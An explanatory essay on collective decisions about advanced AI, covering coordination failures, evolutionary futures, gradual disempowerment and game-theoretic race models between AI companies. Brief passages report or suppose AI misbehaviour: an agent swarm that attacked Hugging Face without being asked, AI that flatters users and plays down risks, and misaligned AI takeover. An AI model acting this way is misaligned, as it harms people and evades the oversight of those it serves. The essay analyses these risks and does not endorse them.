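# Whether society will choose a good path for advanced AI: collective decisions and the role of well-meaning people

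## What it means for a society to choose a path for AI

Companies, governments and citizens are making decisions that together set the path of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These decisions determine how fast developers make it more capable, which safeguards they must build, who controls the strongest systems and what people may use them for. A society chooses its path to the extent that the outcome follows from people's deliberate decisions. Whether that happens, and whether the outcome is good, depends partly on the character of the people involved and partly on the arrangements under which they act. Game theorists, political scientists and moral philosophers have each studied part of this question.

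Society may have little time to choose a path for AI. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models of their time. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI progress began to accelerate sharply again around the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. Amodei also described how a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) belonging to the rival company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet. The essay appeared on 12 September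 2026, and within nine hours Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

### Why technical safety does not settle the question

A method for making AI safe protects nobody until developers use it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, builds the essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* on this gap. What Carlsmith calls the problem profile is how hard the technical problem turns out to be: which training methods tend to produce an AI that hides its real aims, for instance, or how much performance developers lose if they keep a system's reasoning legible to humans. People can discover these facts but cannot change them. The competence profile is how well civilisation responds. The chance of failure depends on both:

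P(failure) = the sum, over all possible problem profiles, of P(profile) × P(failure given that profile)

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much a civilisation's response can matter. Assume the problem it faces is equally likely to be easy or hard. A careful civilisation that fails 2% of the time on the easy problem and 40% of the time on the hard one fails 21% of the time overall. A careless civilisation, with failure rates of 20% and 90%, fails 55% of the time. The easy problem accounts for 10 of those 55 percentage points, although a careful civilisation would almost always solve it.

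Carlsmith further divides competence into safety progress (learning to build more capable systems safely), risk evaluation (knowing how dangerous a given step would be) and capability restraint (holding back when the danger is too great). He compares this to exploring a dark cave where poisonous slime covers parts of the rock. The explorers need a heat lamp to melt the slime, a torch to see it, and the patience to stand still until it has melted.

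When several developers are building advanced AI, one developer's caution is not enough, because a hastier one can still cause a disaster. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) therefore treats failures of coordination as a danger in their own right, alongside the technical risk. The paper is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across the board. Even if a remedy exists, developers racing to build superintelligence first may not use it, because they may spend less on safety research, refuse to wait while controls are installed and tested, or reject controls that make the system slower or more expensive to run.

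Amodei (2026) makes a stronger claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the odds of an AI disaster are not fixed and that people can make the risks very small with the right choices. Carlsmith's formula supports the first part but does not guarantee the second. In the invented example, the careful civilisation still fails on the hard problem 40% of the time, so Amodei's optimism partly depends on the real problem being easier than that.

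### Two standards for a good path

People who hope that AI will "go well" may mean different outcomes. The modest hope is to avoid catastrophe. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) lists three forms a permanent catastrophe could take: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a lasting dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a form with little or no value.

The ambitious hope is for a mostly-great future, one that achieves most of the achievable value. The term comes from *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse. *Better Futures* defines a mostly-great future as one with at least 50% of the value of a "best feasible" future, and a near-best future as one with at least 90%. The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

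To compare the two hopes, let S be the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, and let F be the value of the future if it does, as a share of the best feasible value. The expected value of the future is then S × F. MacAskill's illustrative figures are S = 80% and F = 10%. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise S to 100% and add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Raising F to 100% while leaving S at 80% would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. On these figures, a civilisation that avoids catastrophe still achieves only 10% of the best feasible value, far short of the 50% mark.

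The ratio depends heavily on the assumption that a surviving civilisation would reach 10% of what is possible. If it would reach 80%, with the same chance of survival, the ratio is exactly 1. Philosophers dispute how good the future would be by default, and MacAskill points out another weakness, which is that it is unclear how much anyone can do today to raise F.

Even a pleasant world could count as a failure by the ambitious standard. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, give the example of a world in which everyone permanently lives as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries. Most people would gladly accept that world, but a classical utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, would consider nearly all the attainable value lost. How demanding the standard is therefore depends on one's ethics. Bostrom and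 colleagues try to stay neutral by describing the goal loosely, as a future that appeals widely, includes everyone and takes account of all beings whose interests are at stake.

### Nobody, a few or many

A society can arrive at its future without anyone having chosen it. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The historical example is farming, which fed more people from the same land. Farming communities therefore tended to win territory from hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were sicker and worse nourished. Assadi still counts a compromise that leaves all sides partly unsatisfied as a choice, along with competition that people set up on purpose, as in markets and elections.

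A simple model shows how people can reach an outcome that none of them wants. Two frontier companies, A and B, each choose between racing (developing AI capabilities as fast as possible) and pacing (limiting capability growth to a speed that safety work and institutions can match). The payoffs are invented. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
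| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing, since racing lets it take B's customers. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. A gets one point more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race, and each gets 2 when it could have had 3. That outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no party can gain by changing only its own choice. The situation is a collective action problem, because each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had acted together.

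If the payoff for racing alone fell from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because an accident would ruin the reckless company too, mutual pacing would also become an equilibrium. Each company would then hold back if it had good reason to believe that the other would.

A few people can also set the path for everyone if they control a government or a company with a commanding lead. The obvious danger is a future that a minority forces on the rest, which Ord calls an enforced dystopia. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a path that gives one actor a decisive advantage may sometimes be better, because that actor could stabilise the world when a failure of coordination threatens it.

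Many people can also make the choice together, by voting, bargaining or deliberating. Social choice is the study of rules for combining many people's preferences or judgements into one decision. Its theorists ask which rules are fair, and when reasonable individual views add up to an inconsistent or unwelcome result.

Wide participation can still produce a bad result. Ord's list also includes a desired dystopia, which most of its inhabitants want. The EA Forum contributors illustrate it with a scenario from Bostrom, in which people hand over more and more of life to digital minds that turn out to have no conscious experience. The society appears to be thriving, but it contains nobody whose life can go well or badly.

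### Who holds which decision in December 2026

The leaders of frontier companies decide when to train a model, how long to test it and whether to release it. In the United States, the federal government has largely left those decisions to them. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Donald Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as formal self-regulation in which the companies accept outside evaluators and independent board oversight, with a vague reference to future laws that leaves room for stricter rules. Governments could do much more, since only they can bind companies that refuse. Amodei (2026) argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that governments should use this power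 with restraint, because it coerces people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right.

Anthropic's investors get little say in how the company is run. When it filed in October 2026 to go public, it created five classes of stock and offered only one for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general matters through a single special share, and a separate trust elects most of the board. Popular AI (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that this arrangement could shield long-term research from demands for quick returns, but also concentrates authority in a very small group.

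Employees of AI companies have no vote on the pace of development either, though the companies need their work and the public may listen to them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research if necessary.

Voters choose the people who write the laws. In the US congressional elections of November 2026, anger over data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, helped Democrats win control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). AI and cryptocurrency companies together spent $250 million, but the side they backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Voting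 for a member of Congress is still an imprecise and indirect way to shape AI policy, because a vote also reflects opinions on many other matters and takes effect only when legislators act.

Formally, then, a few people make the choice, but many who work for them doubt that they are free to choose. The employees who signed the July statement wrote that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is the situation shown in the payoff table.

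### Good intentions, good judgement and power

A well-meaning actor is a person or organisation that wants AI to go well for everyone and accepts some loss to itself to help bring that about. The definition includes the loss because it is easy to endorse caution without giving anything up. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, made this point on the day the company leaders called for a slower pace, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, Sacks said, people would know that the companies were trying to get rules that favoured them or to influence the election. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that the company had at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. If so, Anthropic fits the definition, but this is Amodei's own account.

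People who mean well can still be wrong about which path to choose. Assadi observes that choosing a future requires a great deal of knowledge about the long-run effects of each course of action, and leaves open whether people can ever know enough. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal to pause AI made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. The people who called for that pause presumably wanted much the same outcome as Amodei. If so, one side misjudged the timing, and we can't tell which from their intentions.

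Power raises a different difficulty, because an actor can have it without deserving it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to an industry that polices itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning the race. Other well-meaning actors have too little power. If company A in the table paces whatever B does, A's payoff falls from 2 to 1, B's rises from 2 to 4, and the frontier moves at B's speed. Amodei sees the same limit between countries, since Chinese projects will overtake American companies that slow down by more than their lead. A lead gives a well-meaning company room to slow down and more influence over its rivals, but as Amodei concedes, a company that stays ahead also speeds up the whole field.

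## How competition can produce a future nobody chose

A company can slow down without falling behind its rivals only while it has a lead. Tribes, states and armies have faced the same limit for thousands of years, because those that failed to match their rivals tended to lose land or power to them. In a 2023 paper, Assadi asks how much of humanity's future this competitive pressure could determine.

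Assadi calls a future evolutionary if the world stays significantly different from what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition began. Such a future is not necessarily bad. The definition covers only futures in which humanity survives. Most extinction risks also involve a collective action problem, such as the one that stops states from giving up nuclear weapons, but Assadi sets those risks aside.

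### Farming, and two ways it could happen again

Hunter-gatherers who lost their land to the more numerous farmers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since nobody had made a decision. Stone Age people had no way to agree on anything across a continent.

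So far, each technological revolution has changed which practices win out in competition. Farming societies replaced foragers, and industry later transformed those farming societies. If technology stopped advancing, whichever practices were winning at that point could stay dominant indefinitely.

Competition can also change what the decision-makers want. Assadi imagines digital minds that copy and modify themselves, gradually losing every trait that does not help them work. Settlers in space might likewise lose ground to others who use all their resources to reproduce and claim more territory. Even a small difference in growth can be enough. In a hypothetical example, two communities start out equal in size. One puts everything into expansion and grows by 3% a year, while the other spends something on art and leisure and grows by 2%. After 500 years, the first is about 131 times as large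 and makes up more than 99% of the population, although nobody has fought or changed their mind. If the settlers then stopped competing and chose together, most of the people choosing would care only about growth.

### Moloch

People can fall into such a trap even when they understand it. In the 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", the blogger Scott Alexander used the name Moloch, taken from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, for the incentives that keep people in situations they all dislike. One example is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's pollution costs every farm $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, none earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm installs one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches off the filter saves $300 and loses only $1, earning $999 while the others earn $699. Every other farmer has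 the same incentive to switch off the filter, so the lake ends up as dirty as before.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, objects that real people are not wholly selfish and that they usually meet again. In the fish-farm case, repetition can make honesty pay. If all the farmers abandon their filters for good once anyone cheats, a cheat gets $999 for one month and nothing afterwards, while an honest farmer gets $700 every month. Any farmer who values a dollar next month at 30 cents or more today does better by staying honest. The threat works only if the others notice the cheating and have time to respond, which may not be true in a race to build powerful AI.

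The reply also disputes the farming example, which Alexander uses too. It blames the poor health of early farmers on ignorance about diet and beliefs that glorified war. Better knowledge might have improved their meals, but a band that knew farming made people ill would still have faced pressure to farm from larger farming communities nearby.

Alexander grants that competition has not yet destroyed everything people value. Spare resources, physical limits, and the need for companies to please customers and politicians to please voters have all held it back. New technology can weaken each of these restraints. For example, the owner of a coffee plantation has to offer conditions that workers will accept, but only until robots can pick the coffee.

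### Three conditions that would let people choose

A world government could stop this process by force. It would have no rivals to fear, so it could ban practices that win competitions but that nobody wants in the long run. Political units have grown from bands to cities to superpowers, though no state has ever ruled the whole world. Assadi suggests that national elites might gradually merge, or that one country might conquer the rest after a burst of growth. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar acceleration, which AI able to do nearly all human work might cause, could take a country from 15% to 95%. The danger is that a world government could become a tyranny. People living under a global dictatorship would have no neighbouring countries to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

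Strong multilateral coordination would achieve the same result by agreement. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for a starting place, moved along one spot each day and policed the system themselves. Countries have also cooperated to restrict CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

Larger bargains can fail even among rational parties, because each side may know things the other does not, or because neither can commit to keeping the agreement. Suppose two countries agree that the first would win a war between them 60% of the time. They could split the disputed land 60–40 and avoid the war. But the second country has to worry that the first, strengthened by its new land, will later demand more.

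AI may make binding agreements easier. Assadi mentions AI assistants for negotiators, cryptographic methods that reveal only the facts a bargain requires, and "treaty bots", machines that rivals build together to enforce a deal. Each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the machine, which a 2015 programming contest showed is hard. Contestants had to write inspection software for a nuclear disarmament treaty that looked honest to expert readers but was not. The winning program could pass off an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead. A programming language that allows mathematical proofs about a program might have blocked the trick, though people can still misunderstand what a proof covers. Bargaining would also be easier if people's moral views converged.

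If defence were much easier than attack, a community would not need an agreement with its rivals, because it could ignore them and still keep its independence. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers could not cross the sea to reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, which would protect anyone living in one group from attack by another. It is unclear whether technology will favour defence before then.

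### A lower bound

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are missing, its probability must be at least as high as the chance that they are all missing. Write G for a world government, C for strong coordination and D for a strong defensive advantage:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no G) × P(no C, given no G) × P(no D, given no G and no C)

The true figure may be higher than this minimum, because a world government could exist and still fail to restrain competition. Someone who thinks each condition is 50% likely gets a minimum of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. At 80% each, each condition has a 0.2 chance of failing, and the minimum falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

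Each probability has to account for the earlier failures. If distrust between great powers prevents a world government, it will probably hinder treaties too. Suppose a world government is 80% likely, strong coordination is 50% likely without one, and a defensive advantage is 50% likely if both fail. The minimum is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, about six times the figure from using 80% for all three. The formula also leaves out the possibility that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. If the chance of that is 10%, the result has to be multiplied by 0.9.

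Assadi argues that nobody can dismiss an evolutionary future without being very confident about how the world will develop, but does not defend a specific estimate of its probability. Being 99% sure that a particular condition will hold is enough to lower the minimum probability to 1% or less, but few people have grounds for that much confidence about any of the conditions.

The weakest part of the derivation is the claim that competition inevitably determines the outcome when the three conditions are missing. None of them holds for the world as a whole today, yet many practices that put a country at a disadvantage persist. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and relaxing the rules would probably help their economies. Constitutions and religions also preserve old decisions for centuries. If competition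 determines the outcome only half the time when the conditions are missing, the 12.5% minimum drops to 6.25%.

Assadi suspects that this freedom is temporary. People now live far above subsistence and can do things that do not help them compete. Technology also changes so quickly that the institutions best suited to one stage do not have time to spread everywhere before the next stage begins. Both advantages could disappear if growth reaches physical limits. The persistence of unprofitable practices is therefore better evidence about the coming decades than about the distant future.

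A future nobody chose could still be good. Today's world contains many good things and is largely a product of competition, and writers who have tried to picture an evolutionary future disagree about how pleasant life in it would be. But the traits that help something compete don't necessarily make it worth having. If the best possible future is far better than a merely good one, a world shaped by competition could easily miss most of the possible value.

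### Losing influence while AI does as it is told

Assadi's argument covers very long periods. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how competition could make humans lose control of the future much sooner, without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or any AI seeking power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. That dependence may matter more than deliberate steering.

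The economy is the clearest example of this. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. Businesses supply what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work. If AI does that work more cheaply, wages stop supporting that demand. Companies that insist on close human oversight become slower and lose business to their rivals. People might still grow richer for a time, but if their income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share of spending would fall to a fiftieth of what it was. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and some people could no longer afford necessities.

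Governments have also needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits with rentier states, which get most of their income from oil and similar sources and so depend less on their people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. It claims that most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with that country's wealth. The comparison works better as a warning that citizens may lose political influence, since a rich government can buy their loyalty without giving them a say in decisions.

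Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such an ideology spreading anyway. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the whole decline starts with culture, because people's values determine how they govern the economy and the state. Its evidence is the effect of social media algorithms on politics, for which it cites a 2014 work, so the claim about where the decline starts remains largely theoretical.

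Kulveit and colleagues think that using one of these systems to correct another can backfire. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, citizens become dependent on the state as it stops needing them. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

Organisations could drift away from human interests even if their AI systems faithfully carry out every instruction, whether to cut a company's costs, draft a law or hold a reader's attention. This drift could begin before AI systems work independently. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 paper on how people use AI assistants, points out that people will probably first compete against teams of humans and AI. If so, efficient teams could win even when their work reflects human values less well than the work it replaces.

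Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many decisions people still make, requiring human oversight of critical ones, taxing AI revenue and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect the limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopts them gives up some of the economic benefit and may fall behind countries that don't. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the danger is real and knows of no good solution either.

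### Would everyone lose, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply, accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human by default. The leaders of a few governments and AI companies would also keep their formal powers. If AI did what they wanted, they could ask it for honest advice, learn that they were about to lose control and agree to prevent it. The reply considers the disempowerment of all humans, with AI technically under control, about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve).

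Owning capital may protect people less than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But those entrepreneurs were people too, so the example shows one elite replacing another rather than humans as a group losing out. If the reply is right, most people would lose their say either way, but a small group would still be choosing the path. That failure differs from an evolutionary future and calls for checks on the few people in charge.

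The same reply also describes a version of the danger that its author found more convincing than expected. In it, about 20 frontier companies compete, and customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, such as the idea that an AI may spend resources on whatever it likes. Careful people keep their money for a while, but they use AI less and found fewer companies, so their share shrinks. The AI is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that this halfway state would last, since millions of AI systems could be put to work on fixing it. It adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could improve on human judgement, and that a slow decline leaves time to respond.

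In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the feedback in the scenario only ever makes matters worse, as though societies would slide towards disaster without noticing or fighting back. People act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, and fear of AI could likewise set off political conflict long before AI has taken over the economy. Local opposition to new data centres fits this account better than one of quiet decline.

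Resistance can matter even if it does not succeed at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it, and that dependence on AI does not by itself lead to either. A society could hand many decisions to AI and still recover, as long as its citizens kept some way of taking them back. The hardest losses to reverse would be those Kulveit and colleagues describe in the state, where automated police and soldiers could put down a protest that human ones might have refused to suppress.

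## When rivals race and when they slow down

A company that would lose customers by slowing down alone may want to slow down if its rivals do the same. When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause that every competitor joined, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take these answers as a sign that each company would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did too.

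In what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, as in the payoff table for companies A and B. In a stag hunt, each side does best by holding back if the other holds back, and by racing if the other races. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. The table for A and B becomes a stag hunt if the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2.5.

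In a stag hunt, A's best choice depends on how likely A thinks B is to pace. If that probability is p, pacing is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) to A and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), so pacing is better when p is above two-thirds. Good evidence that B will pace may therefore be enough to make A pace too. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for A at every value of p, so someone has to change the payoffs, for instance by fining companies that race.

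### Which game describes AI

Many politicians and company leaders talk about AI as if it were a prisoner's dilemma, especially between the United States and China. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this in *Against racing to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every kind of thinking. The philosophers start with the payoffs they think supporters of a race have in mind, then change three of them.

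| Result for one country | Supporters' view | With the dangers of a race | With a smaller prize | With gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoff when both race falls from 2 to 1 because a race makes several disasters more likely, including a takeover by misaligned AI and a war to stop a rival from winning. AI could also help a military find its enemy's nuclear submarines, which would weaken deterrence. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it.

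The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate everyone else. Dominance could require a very large lead, and a country falling behind could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. The payoff when both hold back rises from 3 to 5 because countries that cooperate could share safety methods and check each other's compliance.

The argument depends mostly on this last change. Without it, racing is never worse than holding back, because a country gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final numbers, holding back is better if the rival has more than a one-in-three chance of doing the same. They do not estimate how likely the necessary cooperation is, and they warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order. They take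 no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They think nobody faces such a rival, and that a country that starts racing makes its rival more likely to follow.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligence, using the term "trust dilemma" for the stag hunt. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, works out how dangerous AI has to be for the game to change. Suppose a side that builds superintelligence safely gains W, a disaster costs everyone D, and q is the probability that the builder causes a disaster. If nobody builds it, nothing changes and both sides get 0. Building alone is then worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when

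q > W / (W + D)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, but the worse losing is, the more each side needs to trust the other to hold back. Suppose disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, there is a 20% chance of disaster if either or both sides build, and each side has an even chance of winning if both build. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it is more than 44% sure that the other will. If losing is five times as bad, it has to be more than 71% sure.

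The threshold also depends on whose gains and losses count. A commenter on the post points out that superintelligence could mean the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, so a leader who thinks in personal terms might value winning almost as much as avoiding disaster, which would put the threshold close to 50%. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) defends the prisoner's dilemma as a description of AI development, but only where racing is the better choice whatever the others do. So the two camps mostly disagree about the payoffs, and a leader who thinks the risk is 2% may be in a different game from one who thinks it is 20%.

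### Trading safety for speed

These tables treat racing as a single choice with a fixed danger. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of an AI race, lets each team choose how much danger to accept. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

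A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × se/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

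s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams both choose full safety and there is no disaster. Five teams each choose s = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins. It gives up just enough safety to make overtaking unattractive to the runner-up, so its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. With a lead of 1, it can be completely safe.

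The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The danger is lowest in every row of the table when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a new reason to take risks. Adding teams usually raises the danger too. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

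Each team in this model chooses once and never sees how the others respond. Companies developing AI over several years can watch each other and change their minds, which makes threats and promises possible.

### Racing and pacing over time

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model a race of this kind between two companies that want only profit. At every moment, each company chooses a speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full racing). Its capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents how far alignment research has come or how well prepared institutions are, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Pacing means advancing at speed g, level with the threshold.

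A disaster can happen only while the more capable company is above the threshold, and it would end both companies' profits for good. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, may grow as the leader gets further above the threshold, but it does not depend on the follower's capability.

A company with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB). Its profit grows at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together. They discount later profits at rate r.

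Two comparisons explain most of the results. If both companies race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they face the hazard. Pacing together is therefore better for both only if the hazard is greater than that extra growth. If a leader's rival will race no matter what, the rival's progress will hurt the leader either way, so the leader gives up (1 − g)α of growth by slowing down. Because this loss is larger, slowing down is justified only at a higher hazard.

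Fudenberg and Koh handle a hazard that changes during the race by calculating an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. From there up to (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and endless racing is not.

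In their worked example, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, so either outcome is possible. In units of a company's starting profit rate, the values are:

- Both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400
- Both race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + 0.9) = 1/2.9 = 0.345

Each company is about 16% better off if both pace. But suppose one company is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1 and slows to speed g while its rival keeps racing. The rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the leader's profit stays flat, because its own progress adds as much as its rival's progress takes away. If both then race, the leader earns 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would have earned by racing all along. If the rival instead starts pacing once it has caught up, the leader earns 0.370, which is more than it would have earned by racing.

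The same calculation for a lower and a higher hazard gives one example in each of the other ranges.

| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader slows, rival never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.379 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.322 |

At 0.4, both companies prefer to race. At 1.2, the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, because a short period of safety is worth more to it than its lead.

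Companies can sustain pacing with a threat like the one in the fish-farm example. Each paces as long as the other does, and races forever if the other starts racing. Faster safety research also helps, because companies that pace then give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and endless racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a constant hazard of 0.9.

Agreeing to slow down is also easier before capabilities have outrun safety by much, because companies already above the threshold remain in danger while they stop and wait for safety to catch up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two equally capable companies prefer waiting to racing only if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold, a gap that safety research would close in about 0.12 units of time.

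### Hidden models

In the analysis so far, each company can see at once when its rival speeds up, but real companies keep new models private for a while before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between developing a model and deploying it. In this version, the rival can't see a model until it is deployed, and until then the model earns no money and poses no danger.

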